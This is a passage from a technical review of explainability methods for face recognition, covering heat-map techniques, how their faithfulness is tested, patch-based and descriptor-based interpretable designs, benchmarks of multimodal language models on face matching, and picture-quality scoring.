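where f_i(a) is the strength of feature i in the first picture and d_i is its direction. The dictionary has more directions than the embedding has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and different features affect each other's contributions. "Beard" in one picture can raise or lower the score through "baseball cap" in the other. With 32 active features in each embedding, the sum has 1,024 terms, and with 400 it has 160,000. The parts of the embeddings that the autoencoder failed to rebuild contribute to the real score as well.

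Even an accurate account of those terms might not explain why the search picked this man. If the gallery contains thousands of older men with beards, the same feature raises all their scores. To explain the result, an investigator would need to know what put him ahead of the others.

Stevens and colleagues test a feature's effect more directly. They set the feature to zero, rebuild the embedding and add back whatever the autoencoder had left out, so that only that feature changes. In their experiments with bird pictures, changing the features for particular markings altered the predicted species as expected. An investigator could do the same with both faces and see whether they still matched. FaceMINT compares photographs with edited copies of themselves, and SCOUT reports averages over many pairs, so neither traces a particular false match to its causes.

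Removing one feature at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose "beard" and "heavy eyebrows" each contribute 0.09 to a match score of 0.62. Removing either one lowers the score to 0.53, which is still a match, so neither seems necessary. Removing both lowers it to 0.44, which is too low for a match. Finding such combinations means testing features in pairs, and there are 496 pairs with 32 active features and 79,800 with 400. Testing groups of three would take even more work.

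## Do heat maps show what the network used?

A heat map colours the parts of a face that supposedly raised or lowered a similarity score. An investigator can see that the colour lies on the nose or the beard, so nobody has to name the feature. On average, the better methods mark regions that affect the score more than randomly chosen pixels do. But methods with almost equal test results can mark different parts of the same face, and the map of a false match can look much like the map of a correct one.

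### Why methods for classifiers do not transfer directly

Researchers developed most heat-map methods for classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. RISE, a method from 2018, covers parts of a picture with random masks and records the probability that the classifier still gives to a class such as "dog" under each mask. The heat map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by its probability. A face recognition network has no class for a stranger at an airport gate, so it provides no such probability. Its score also depends on both pictures being compared, so a face could match one picture mainly through the nose and another mainly through the eyebrows.

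Shadman, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization*, avoided the problem by turning a recognition network into a classifier. They trained an AdaFace network further on pictures of 530 people, until it named the right person in 96.33% of test pictures. Their maps show what separates one of the 530 from the most similar others. The maps can't explain a comparison with anyone outside the 530, and the extra training may have changed what the network relies on.

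The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and use the similarity score in place of the class probability. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) did this with RISE in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*. Others have adapted Grad-CAM, a popular method that calculates importance on a coarse grid inside the network, often 7 by 7 cells. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. With a 7 by 7 grid and a 112-pixel crop, that is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this assumption in *FAME*. It held roughly in a shallow face network, but in deeper ones the cells in the top row depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map could therefore highlight the forehead when the network had used the nose.

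### Covering parts of the face

CorrRISE needs no access to the inside of the network. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) describe it in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*. To explain the score of pictures A and B, the software follows these steps:

1. It places ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random on picture A. Allowing for overlaps, they hide about half of the picture on average.
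2. It computes the embedding of the covered picture and its similarity score with the uncovered picture B.
3. It repeats this with 1,000 different masks and records every score.
4. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the score.
5. It does the same with B covered and A left alone.

The software covers one picture at a time because a network can match two unrelated faces merely because both have black squares on them. The value of the map at pixel p is

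$$r(p) = \frac{\sum_k \big(M_k(p) - \bar M(p)\big)\,(s_k - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \big(M_k(p) - \bar M(p)\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}}$$

where M_k(p) is 1 if mask k leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, s_k is the score with that mask, and the bars mark averages over all the masks. A positive value means that the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, so the map marks the pixel as similar in the two pictures. A negative value marks it as dissimilar.

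Suppose a picture has only four regions. The eyes add 0.3 to the score, the nose 0.2, the mouth 0.2 and the background 0, so the score is 0.7 with nothing covered. There are six ways to cover two of the four regions. The score is 0.5 with the eyes and either the nose or the mouth visible, 0.4 with the nose and mouth, 0.3 with the eyes and background, and 0.2 with the background and either the nose or the mouth.

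The table compares three ways of making a map. The first adds up the scores of all the masks that leave a region visible, as Lu and Ebrahimi's version of RISE does. The other two use correlation.

| Region | True contribution | Sum of scores | Correlation, always two regions covered | Correlation, a coin toss for each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
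| Mouth | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Background | 0 | 0.7 | −0.93 | 0 |

The sum gives the background more than half as much weight as the eyes, although the background contributes nothing to the score. When two regions are covered each time, correlation wrongly marks the background as strongly dissimilar, because whenever the background is visible, two of the three parts of the face are hidden and the score is low. Using a separate coin toss for each region removes this link, and the background gets a value of zero.

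CorrRISE also uses a fixed number of squares, so each square that lands on the background leaves one fewer to cover the face. The effect should be much weaker with ten overlapping squares than in the example, but it may help explain why CorrRISE's dissimilar regions often lie on the background, as Lu and colleagues report. Zhang and Günther saw the same pattern when they ran CorrRISE, and consider it an error if the background does not influence the embedding.

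Covering both pictures 1,000 times takes 2,000 passes through the network, while the score itself takes two. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, by Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame (2025), reports that xFace, a similar method with a more systematic set of masks, needs 2,260 passes for one map. On an ordinary processor, xFace took 61 seconds per pair, while computing the score and a random map took 0.11 seconds.

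### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Gradient methods calculate how much an output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network calculates this for every pixel. xSSAB divides the products that make up the score into those above and those below a threshold, then traces each group back to the picture. In the Notre Dame test, it took about half a second per pair.

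Gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, which makes the maps noisy. In *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) tried to steady them by tracing each number in the embedding separately. If a_k is the kth of the N numbers in the embedding of picture A, the software first calculates

$$G_k = \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial A}, \qquad \tilde G_k = \frac{|G_k|}{\lVert G_k \rVert}$$

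G_k is a map of how strongly each pixel affects that number. The second step removes the signs and scales every map to the same overall size. The software then adds the maps up:

$$S_A = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \tilde G_k \left( w_k - \frac{t}{N} \right), \qquad w_k = \frac{a_k b_k}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Here w_k is the kth product in the cosine and t is the match threshold. The w_k add up to the similarity score, so the bracketed terms add up to the score minus the threshold. Pixels with a positive total form the similar map, and those with a negative total form the dissimilar map.

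The method's weakness is that it interprets each of the 512 numbers separately, even though rotating all the embeddings changes the individual products without changing any score. In the earlier three-number example, with a threshold of 0.5, the rotation changes the second number's weight from 0.31 to −0.19. Two systems that give the same result for every match could therefore produce different maps, with the second number counting towards similarity in one and dissimilarity in the other.

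FAME works from the score as a whole, so rotation does not affect it. It adapts a technique for attacking networks, which changes a picture in many tiny steps until the network's output changes. Each step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{\max|\nabla L|}$$

where x is the picture, ∇L is the gradient of the quantity L that the software is reducing, and η is 1/255, one level of brightness. For similar regions, L is the similarity score. After 500 steps, the software measures how far each pixel has moved in either direction, blurs the result and scales its highest value to 1. The map therefore shows where small changes lower the score most effectively, which need not be where a person would see a resemblance.

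To find dissimilar regions, FAME reduces 1 minus the score. At the start, the gradient of this quantity is the exact opposite of the gradient used for similar regions. Because FAME ignores whether a pixel's value rose or fell, the two maps would be identical after one step. Any difference between them comes from later steps, as the two altered pictures diverge.

Gradient methods aren't always faster than methods that cover parts of the face. Zhang and Günther timed five methods on 700 pairs, one pair at a time. Grad-CAM took about 0.5 seconds per pair, FAME 3.0, CorrRISE with 500 masks 10.6 and the feature-guided method 13.7. The feature-guided method needs a backward pass for each of the 512 numbers, although Lu and colleagues had presented it as an efficient alternative to covering parts of the face. Zhang and Günther had to write their own version of it, which may have been slower than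 the original.

### Removing the marked pixels

The usual test of a heat map has two parts. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map marks as most important, and measures how quickly recognition fails. In insertion, the tester starts with a blank picture and adds the pixels in the same order. Each part produces a curve, and the area under it is the score. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

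Lu and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and from CPLFW, a version with larger differences in head angle:

| Method | Deletion, ordinary pairs | Insertion, ordinary pairs | Deletion, different angles | Insertion, different angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 18.01 | 78.50 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 20.66 | 76.68 |
| Feature-guided | 25.67 | 84.43 | 21.41 | 73.04 |
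| xSSAB | 27.02 | 83.69 | 23.25 | 71.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 | 39.53 | 59.94 |

Grad-CAM is clearly worse, but the order of the leading methods is less certain. In the same group's paper on the feature-guided method, that method has a better deletion score than CorrRISE on ordinary pairs (24.18 compared with 24.51). In each paper, the newly proposed method scores best on this measure.

CorrRISE's dissimilar maps did much worse. On pairs of different people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, its deletion score was 79.64, compared with 44.99 for the feature-guided method (lower is better). Such pairs already have low similarity scores, so covering part of a face changes them little. Lu and colleagues partly corrected this by also pasting the covered parts of picture A onto picture B and comparing the result with the original B. The similarity score then falls most when the pasted parts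 differ most from B's. This lowered the deletion score to 63.65.

Ozturk and colleagues added random maps as a baseline. They tracked the similarity score instead of accuracy, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Map | Deletion, ordinary pairs | Insertion, ordinary pairs | Deletion, frontal and side views | Insertion, frontal and side views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
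| xSSAB | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.588 |
| xFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 0.262 | 0.805 |

Removing the pixels that xSSAB marked lowered the similarity faster than removing random ones, but adding them to a blank picture restored it no faster than adding random ones. xFace was far better than random on average, but for some pairs its scores fell to the level of chance. An investigator who has to explain one pair can't tell from a good average whether the map for that pair is one of the failures. A stricter test would compare the maps with a fixed map that marks the eyes and nose of every face, instead of a random one.

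Lu and colleagues checked for that kind of fixed pattern by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. In the examples they show, CorrRISE's maps then became meaningless, so the method does not simply colour the middle of every face. This test shows that the maps depend on the network, but they could still mark the wrong regions.

A more basic problem with deletion and insertion is that they test the network on pictures unlike any face it learned from. If blacking out the nose lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of useful information or the black area and its edges. Lu and Ebrahimi fill the gaps with the picture's average value to reduce this disturbance. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Zhang and Günther point out that modern networks can recognise very blurred images, so blurring may not remove the information. The tests may also favour methods such as CorrRISE, which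 choose important pixels by covering them and are then judged the same way.

### The inpainting game

Changing one part of a face lets testers avoid blank pixels and know in advance what a heat map should mark. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) used software to redraw one region at a time, such as the nose, the eyebrows or one side of the face, in 561 pictures of 95 people. If they redraw only Alice's nose and the network then treats the result as a different person, a map of what distinguishes the two pictures should mark the nose, because the rest of the picture is the same.

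In each round, the testers give the heat-map method two pictures of Alice and an altered copy of the second. The method must mark the parts of the first picture that match the real Alice better than the altered one. The testers then replace the marked pixels with pixels from an altered copy of the first picture, which the method was not given. If the network identifies the mixture as the altered person, the map has marked the pixels that mattered. To penalise maps that mark the whole face, the testers fix the share of unaltered pixels that a method may wrongly mark.

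Most of the redrawn faces did not change enough for the network to treat them as other people. For a 101-layer network, only 543 of 3,648 sets of pictures passed this check. The table gives the share of those 543 sets in which the marked pixels changed the identity.

| Method | 1% of unaltered pixels wrongly marked | 5% wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% |
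| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7% | 58.2% |
| Mean EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% |

Williford and colleagues introduced the two best methods, DISE and subtree EBP. DISE covers small parts of the face, concentrating on areas that appear important in a first, rougher map. The EBP methods trace activity back through the network. Even DISE found enough of the altered region in fewer than half of the sets when it could wrongly mark only 1% of the other pixels.

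Subtree EBP had particular trouble with eyebrows. It succeeded in 6.5% of the eyebrow sets at the strict setting and 94.2% at the looser one. Williford and colleagues explain that it could not separate the eyebrows from the eyes. Such a map might lead an investigator to the right part of the face but not to the right feature.

The game gives better evidence than deletion because the replacement pixels look like part of a face. But it keeps only the cases in which changing one region was enough to change the identity. A false match in practice may depend on small resemblances across the whole face, and success in the game doesn't show that a method can find those. The game's results don't cover CorrRISE, xFace or FAME, which are newer.

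### Maps of obstructed, distant and turned faces

Zhang and Günther tested FAME on faces with sunglasses or scarves, on surveillance pictures from three distances, and on side views. They scored deletion and insertion by the network's accuracy, where guessing would score about 50. The table shows results for their deepest network.

| Pictures | Deletion, FAME | Deletion, CorrRISE | Insertion, FAME | Insertion, CorrRISE |
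|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 56.12 | 58.39 | 92.07 | 91.24 |
| Scarf | 55.13 | 55.52 | 93.43 | 93.43 |
| Surveillance, close | 58.10 | 58.59 | 88.22 | 86.78 |
| Surveillance, medium distance | 57.19 | 57.35 | 82.02 | 80.35 |
| Surveillance, far | 52.73 | 51.38 | 60.15 | 58.79 |
| Frontal and side views | 55.82 | 56.31 | 96.24 | 96.07 |

FAME did slightly better than CorrRISE in most rows. Both insertion scores fell steeply for distant faces. The network itself recognises distant faces less accurately, which would lower the scores even if the maps were perfect, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the maps got worse.

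Researchers would need to compare maps of the same person under different conditions to test whether the maps are stable. Williford and colleagues looked at 16 pictures of each of seven people. The maps mostly marked the nose and mouth in frontal pictures, and also the eyes when the head was turned. The difference could be a fault in the maps, but the network may use different features at different angles.

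Some maps of side views make sense. For one missed match, CorrRISE's map marked the left eye in the frontal picture as dissimilar, and that eye was hidden in the side view. An investigator could use such a map to decide that a low score came from the camera angle rather than a real difference between the faces.

None of these tests isolated the effect of lighting. A black square changes a brightly lit cheek much more than one in deep shadow, so the direction of the light could alter a CorrRISE map. Giving the shadowed cheek little weight would be accurate if the shadow had hidden its details, but would understate their importance if the network could still use them.

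### Maps of right and wrong matches

A common criticism of post-hoc explanations is that correct and incorrect decisions often produce similar heat maps. Ozturk and colleagues repeat it, citing earlier studies, but do not test it. Lu and colleagues show two examples in which an ArcFace network wrongly matched people who looked alike. The CorrRISE heat maps marked the nose and mouth as similar, though less strongly than in the correct matches, and showed no clearly dissimilar region. ArcFace also wrongly matched another pair, which AdaFace correctly rejected. The ArcFace map for that pair showed mainly similar regions, while the AdaFace map showed strongly dissimilar ones.

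A few examples can't show how often this happens, and they don't prove that the maps are unfaithful. If a network wrongly matches two men because it represents their noses similarly, a faithful map should mark the nose, just as it would for a correct match based on the nose. The map describes the network's decision and contains no separate evidence of who the men are, so an investigator who treats a sensible-looking map as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

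The way a map is drawn can also hide how weak a resemblance is. Suppose covering the nose lowers one pair's score by 0.2 and another's by 0.02, and covering any other region also has ten times as much effect on the first pair. CorrRISE would draw the same map for both pairs because their correlations are the same. FAME loses the same information by scaling the highest value in every map to 1. Printing the actual change in the score beside the map would restore it.

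Different methods can also give different explanations for the same result. In one search, CorrRISE and xFace marked the nose and beard of the top candidate, xSSAB emphasised the eyebrows, and the feature-guided method emphasised the nose. Over the whole test set, the four methods scored almost the same, between 14.30 and 15.16 for deletion and between 63.48 and 64.81 for insertion. An investigator can't use those averages to determine whether the beard or the eyebrows mattered in this search.

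Lu and colleagues write that such maps help users understand why a candidate ranks first, but their experiments measure the network's accuracy, not users' decisions. Zhang and Günther leave using FAME's maps with people to future work. A direct test would show examiners correct and false matches, with and without maps, and count how many false matches they accept. A map that makes a false match look well reasoned could lead examiners to accept more of them, even if it accurately shows what the network used.

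## Can a system be built that explains its own matches?

Engineers can design the comparison so that the score is a sum of parts a person can inspect, instead of adding a heat map afterwards. Systems that compare faces patch by patch do this with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they show only where two faces are similar. Systems that give reasons in words are much less accurate so far, and a reason can sound right even if it didn't affect the answer.

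### Comparing faces patch by patch

Ozturk and colleagues, the Notre Dame group that compared heat maps with random ones, built two systems that cut the 112-pixel crop into overlapping square patches, 28 or 56 pixels wide.

The simpler system compares only patches in the same position. A separate network handles each position, except that mirror-image positions on the left and right share one, so 28 networks cover the 49 small patches. The score is

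$$S(A,B) = \sum_i w_i \cos(f_i^A, f_i^B)$$

where f_i^A is the embedding of patch i in picture A, and w_i is a fixed weight for that position, learned from training pairs. If the nose patches have a cosine of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3, they contribute exactly 0.18 to the score.

This system has trouble when the head turns, because it may compare a nose in one picture with a cheek in the other. RRFNet, the group's second system, avoids this by comparing every patch in one picture with every patch in the other. It uses one network for all patches and leaves out the corners of the crop. RRFNet-28 has 33 patches, giving 1,089 pairs, and RRFNet-56 has five, giving 25.

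### How the RRFNet score adds up

RRFNet averages the embeddings of a picture's K patches:

$$F^A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i f_i^A, \qquad F^B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j f_j^B$$

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Its numerator is their product, and multiplying it out gives one term for every pair of patches:

$$F^A \cdot F^B = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^B$$

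The denominator is the length of F^A times the length of F^B. Each length also contains a factor of 1/K, so these factors cancel:

$$\cos(F^A, F^B) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\lVert \sum_i f_i^A \rVert \, \lVert \sum_j f_j^B \rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every pair of patches, so the score is exactly the sum of the pairs' contributions.

Suppose each face has only two patches and each embedding has only two numbers. In picture A, the eyes give (3, 0) and the mouth gives (0, 4). In picture B, the eyes give (3, 1) and the mouth gives (1, 2). The sums are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, so the software divides every product by 25.

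| | Eyes in B | Mouth in B | Total for the patch in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes in A | 9/25 = 0.36 | 3/25 = 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Mouth in A | 4/25 = 0.16 | 8/25 = 0.32 | 0.48 |

The four contributions add up to a score of 0.96. Comparing eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth contributes 0.68, and the other 0.28 comes from comparing eyes with a mouth, which no human examiner would count as a resemblance.

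The totals also don't show what would happen if part of the face were missing. A's eyes and mouth each contribute 0.48. If the software leaves out A's mouth, the score falls only to 0.80, because the denominator shrinks too. If it leaves out A's eyes, the score falls to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, the faces still match without A's mouth but not without A's eyes.

### Accuracy compared with a whole-face network

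Ozturk and colleagues trained all the systems in this table on the 4-million-picture WebFace set, using the same type of 100-layer network. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly. Eclipse tests changes in lighting and Hadrian tests changes in facial hair. Both use mainly frontal pictures.

| System | CFP-FP, frontal against side view | CPLFW, varied angles | Eclipse | Hadrian | Average of seven tests |
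|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, whole face | 99.27 | 94.50 | 84.35 | 93.70 | 95.09 |
| Same position, 28 pixels | 96.99 | 90.32 | 80.05 | 93.60 | 93.12 |
| Same position, 56 pixels | 99.10 | 93.70 | 84.20 | 95.65 | 95.18 |
| Same position, both sizes | 99.17 | 93.65 | 85.12 | 96.87 | 95.51 |
| RRFNet-28 | 99.30 | 94.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 | 95.07 |
| RRFNet-56 | 99.37 | 94.98 | 84.28 | 95.80 | 95.46 |

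The same-position systems all do worse than ArcFace when the angle varies, by up to 4.2 percentage points with small patches. With larger patches they do better on Hadrian, but they beat ArcFace on Eclipse only when they combine both patch sizes. RRFNet recovers the losses on varied angles.

More than four fifths of RRFNet-56's average lead over ArcFace comes from Hadrian. Shaving a beard changes the lower patches but not the upper ones, which may be why patches help on Hadrian. Using a single 56-pixel patch from the top of the face gave 93.72% accuracy on Hadrian pairs, compared with 88.17% for one from the bottom. On CFP-FP, the bottom patch was more accurate, at 98.77% compared with 95.77% for the top patch.

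Small patches reduce accuracy somewhat when the lighting changes. Compared with ArcFace on Eclipse, RRFNet-28 scored about one point lower and the same-position system with 28-pixel patches scored 4.3 points lower. A small patch may contain too little of the face for the network to infer the light's direction, though the researchers did not test this.

RRFNet also takes longer to train than ArcFace, with the 28-pixel version taking 81 hours compared with 17. Once trained, it compares a pair of images in 0.29 seconds on an ordinary processor and outputs the contributions along with the score.

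### What a patch score leaves unexplained

A patch score shows an investigator where two faces are similar but not in what way, because a deep network still turns each patch into 512 unlabelled numbers. If the nose patches contribute 0.1, the cause could be the width of the nostrils, the texture of the skin or a shadow.

The contributions also don't reliably pair a part of one face with the same part of the other. Ozturk and colleagues took pairs of pictures of the same person and checked how often a patch in one picture was most similar to the patch in the same position in the other. This was true of 49.6% of patches on Hadrian but only 20.3% on CFP-FP. Some of the remaining matches may still be reasonable. Neighbouring patches overlap by half, so many of these matches may be only one patch position away, and when the head has turned, the nose should match a different position. An investigator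 would still have to check which of the 1,089 pairs make sense.

Many parts of the face are enough to identify someone, which makes it harder to name the cause of a match. The central 56-pixel patch covers a quarter of the crop but averaged 94.41% on its own, only 0.7 points below the whole face.

Like heat maps, large contributions don't reliably separate correct matches from false ones. When the researchers blurred the regions that contributed most, usually the nose and eyes, scores fell sharply for different-person pairs and in a similar way for same-person pairs.

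RRFNet's maps did better than xFace's in deletion and insertion tests. But the xFace maps explained an ArcFace network, so some of the difference may come from how the two networks react to covered faces.

### Looser ties between explanation and decision

xCos, an earlier design, also reports a similarity for each patch along with its decision. According to Ozturk and colleagues, its network can draw on the whole image when it calculates each one. A high score on the mouth patch could therefore depend partly on the eyebrows. In their tests on frontal and side views, xCos scored 0.354 for deletion and 0.532 for insertion, compared with 0.166 and 0.852 for RRFNet-28. These figures also come from different networks, but they fit the concern that xCos's patch scores describe more than the patch.

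Prototype networks explain a decision by showing examples. The best known, ProtoPNet, learns typical image patches for each class during training, then scores a new picture by how closely parts of it resemble those patches. This could work for an office door that admits 50 known employees, because the system could show which stored picture of an employee's eyes resembled the visitor's. It can't compare two people who weren't in its training data, because it has no prototypes for either.

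Groß and colleagues work around the lack of a class for strangers by training a small network for each person at enrolment. This network, called MOTE, takes an embedding from an existing system such as ArcFace and outputs the probability that the embedding belongs to that person. Training needs only one reference photograph because the software generates artificial variations of its embedding.

MOTE makes it possible to use heat-map methods designed for classifiers, but separate software still draws the map afterwards, and the calculation itself is no easier to read. MOTE also misses more people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, misses on Adience, a set of uncontrolled photographs, rose from 3.87% to 5.58% with ArcFace embeddings and from 3.55% to 9.87% with embeddings from another network, MagFace. MOTE's main benefit is privacy, because it made attempts to infer a person's gender from the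 stored data no better than guessing.

### Reasons in a forensic examiner's words

Forensic examiners who compare faces by eye often follow a list of features published by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group. The list covers 19 parts of the face. Yalavarthi and Ratha (2024), in *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability*, built a system that has to use 120 descriptors from it:

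1. CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, scores how well a face fits each descriptor.
2. The software converts the scores for each part of the face, such as the nose, into shares that add up to 1.
3. A table of learned weights turns the 120 shares into an embedding, and the system compares two embeddings by their cosine as usual.

Engineers call this a concept bottleneck, because all the information the system uses to compare faces has to pass through the named scores. The system explains a match by listing descriptors that are strong in both pictures, and a non-match by listing the parts of the face where the descriptors differ most.

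The descriptors determine the score, but their names may be wrong. No face collection had labels for these features, so training rewarded the system only for correct matching. A descriptor named after chin shape could come to depend on a beard or a shadow if that improved the matches. The features of sparse autoencoders have the same weakness.

Yalavarthi and Ratha show examples of their face explanations but don't measure how often they are true. They measured the explanations only in a chest X-ray version, which learned from radiologists' reports. Its wording scored 0.31 for overlap with the reports, where 1 means identical text. The face version had no such reports to learn from, so how well it describes faces is still unknown.

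The system judged 89.50% of pairs correctly on average over five tests, compared with 97.11% for AdaFace. The gap was largest on AgeDB, which pairs photographs taken many years apart. The system's error rate there was 18.82%, compared with 1.95% for AdaFace. Some descriptors may stop fitting a face as it ages. But the researchers trained only a few layers of the system, on 500,000 pictures, so describing faces in words may not account for the whole loss.

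### Asking a language model to compare faces

Multimodal language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, accept pictures as well as text. A user can give such a model two photographs and ask whether they show the same person, and why. The model can answer in fluent sentences, but nothing in its design ensures that its explanation describes how it reached its answer.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked 27 openly available models for yes-or-no answers on the standard tests. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 81.10%, compared with 97.31% for a dedicated 50-layer network. Several models did no better than guessing, and LLaVA-v1.5-7b scored exactly 50% on all six tests, as it would if it gave the same answer for every pair. Larger models were not always more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.60% with 7 billion parameters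 and 70.29% with 32 billion.

The gap is wider for the infrared pictures that many cameras take in the dark. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) compared such pictures with colour photographs of 51 people. The table gives the share of same-person pairs accepted at a threshold that also accepted 1% of different-person pairs. EdgeFace is a small dedicated network trained only on colour photographs, and xEdgeFace is a version adapted to infrared.

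| Type of picture | Qwen3-VL-8B | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Short-wave infrared | 13.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Thermal | 4.0% | 30.3% | 82.0% |

Showing Qwen3-VL one matching and one non-matching pair beforehand raised its thermal result to 13.2%, but lowered the near-infrared result to 72.0% and the short-wave result to 4.5%.

Even the better models perform poorly at strict thresholds. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models by having them rate the likelihood of a match from 0 to 100. At a false match rate of 0.1%, none accepted more than 26.4% of same-person pairs in a sample from IJB-C. The dedicated networks trained on WebFace accepted more than 97% of such pairs in the full set, at a false match rate of 0.01%. Each of the nine models also took about 20 days on a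 powerful processor to make up to 10,000 comparisons, many involving dozens of pictures.

These three studies left out commercial models, partly because of the licences on the photographs. *FaceXBench*, by Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), includes two commercial models in its test of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. On the face recognition questions, GPT-4o scored 55.62% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 70.00%, compared with 65.50% for people and 81.87% for specialised vision models. Both commercial models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Multiple-choice scores also can't be compared with accuracy in ordinary face verification.

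### Do the stated reasons come from the picture?

The face-matching benchmarks recorded only a yes, a no or a number for each answer, so they can't show whether a model's reasons are true. Yalavarthi and Ratha warn that chatbots can invent details when they explain a match, but don't test how often this happens. At the very least, if a model with 81% accuracy gave a reason for every answer, 19% of its reasons would support a wrong conclusion.

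A description of a face can depend on something other than the picture, as in the training data for one specialised model. In *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) used ChatGPT to write 87,632 answers about 10,954 face photographs. They told ChatGPT each person's age group, gender and ethnicity, and asked it to describe the face from the visual information. They deleted those labels from the questions before training FaceLLM on the answers.

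In a published example, ChatGPT described a boy's eyes as "typical to the ethnic identification provided", so the label had evidently influenced the description. It also described his head as not completely frontal in one answer and as frontal in another. Its instructions were never to say that it couldn't analyse a face, which is a bad rule for pictures too poor to describe. The researchers scored FaceLLM on multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether its free descriptions are accurate.

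Testing a model's explanation takes two steps. Suppose the explanation for a match is that both pictures show a mole on the left cheek. The tester first checks whether the mole is there. If it is, the tester removes it from both pictures and runs the comparison again. If the result is still a match with the same confidence, the mole probably wasn't needed for the answer, even though the description was true.

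### When readable designs cost accuracy

The table shows how many percentage points each design gained or lost against the dedicated network in the same study.

| Design | Labeled Faces in the Wild | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRFNet-56 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.48 | +0.01 |
| Same-position patches, both sizes | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| Forensic descriptors | −1.44 | −7.61 | −5.42 | −16.87 |
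| Qwen2-VL-7B | −6.55 | −11.34 | −16.80 | −32.25 |

Splitting a score by location barely reduces accuracy on these photographs, because the network can still use any detail within each patch. Systems that explain matches in words lose much more accuracy, especially when the angle or the person's age differs between the pictures. An investigator therefore has to choose between an accurate system that shows where two faces are alike and a less accurate one that names the features.

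Matching faces through words might lose less accuracy than the last two rows show, because the descriptor system had limited training and Qwen2-VL's developers did not build it to match faces. Another way to keep the accuracy would be to have a dedicated network make the decision while a language model describes the faces. But the description would then be a post-hoc explanation again, with no guarantee that it reflected what the network used.

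RRFNet's results come from web photographs and frontal portraits, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using patches on surveillance footage. A face 10 metres from the example camera is about 25 pixels across, so a 28-pixel patch of the enlarged face spans only about six original pixels. Small patches already lose some accuracy when the lighting changes, and they may lose more when each one contains so little detail.

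## Can anyone tell when a particular match is unreliable?

An operator can look for signs that a match is wrong without knowing how the network reached it. Software can measure whether the photograph is good enough to use, the operator can check whether other pictures or networks give a different result, and a person can compare the two faces. All these checks have trouble with a sharp photograph of someone who isn't in the gallery but closely resembles someone who is.

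### Scoring the quality of a picture

A quality score is a single number for how useful a picture is for recognition. Babnik, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FROQ*, calculate it from the recognition network's own layers. Networks learn mostly from good pictures, so good pictures tend to produce stronger responses inside them. Some layers show this much more clearly than others, and a short procedure finds the useful ones:

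1. The researchers take 500 face pictures and artificially degrade a third of them.
2. They give each picture a provisional quality label. To do this, they mirror it, add a little noise, and cover one small square of it at a time. The label averages the cosines between the original embedding and those of the three kinds of altered picture.
3. They measure how strongly each layer responds to each picture, and check how closely this ranking of the pictures agrees with the ranking by label.
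4. They start with the layer that agrees best, try adding others from the top ten, and keep the best combination. This was four or five layers, depending on the network.

The labels assume that a small change to a good picture barely moves its embedding. Suppose the embedding of a sharp picture has a cosine of 0.98 with that of its mirror image, 0.99 with that of the noisy version and an average of 0.93 with those of the covered versions. The picture's label is the mean of these three values, 0.97. A blurred picture with values of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.72 gets a label of 0.83.

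After this setup, which takes less than five minutes, the software no longer needs the altered copies. The quality of a new picture is

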